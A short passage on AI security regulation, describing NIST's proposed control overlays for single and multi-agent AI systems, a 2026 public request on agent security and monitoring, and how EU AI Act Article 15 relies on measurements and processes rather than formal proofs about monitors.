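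In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to measure and improve agent security, including how to limit and monitor the access of deployed agents.

Neither Article 15 nor this NIST work requires a formal proof. Article 15 requires measurement of accuracy. For robustness and cybersecurity, it mostly requires processes, through technical and organisational measures suited to the risk. NIST's tests are measurements, and its controls are mostly processes. A proof about the monitor can still be evidence that an assistant resists attack, but the provider would have to explain the proof's assumptions and show that the released product meets them.
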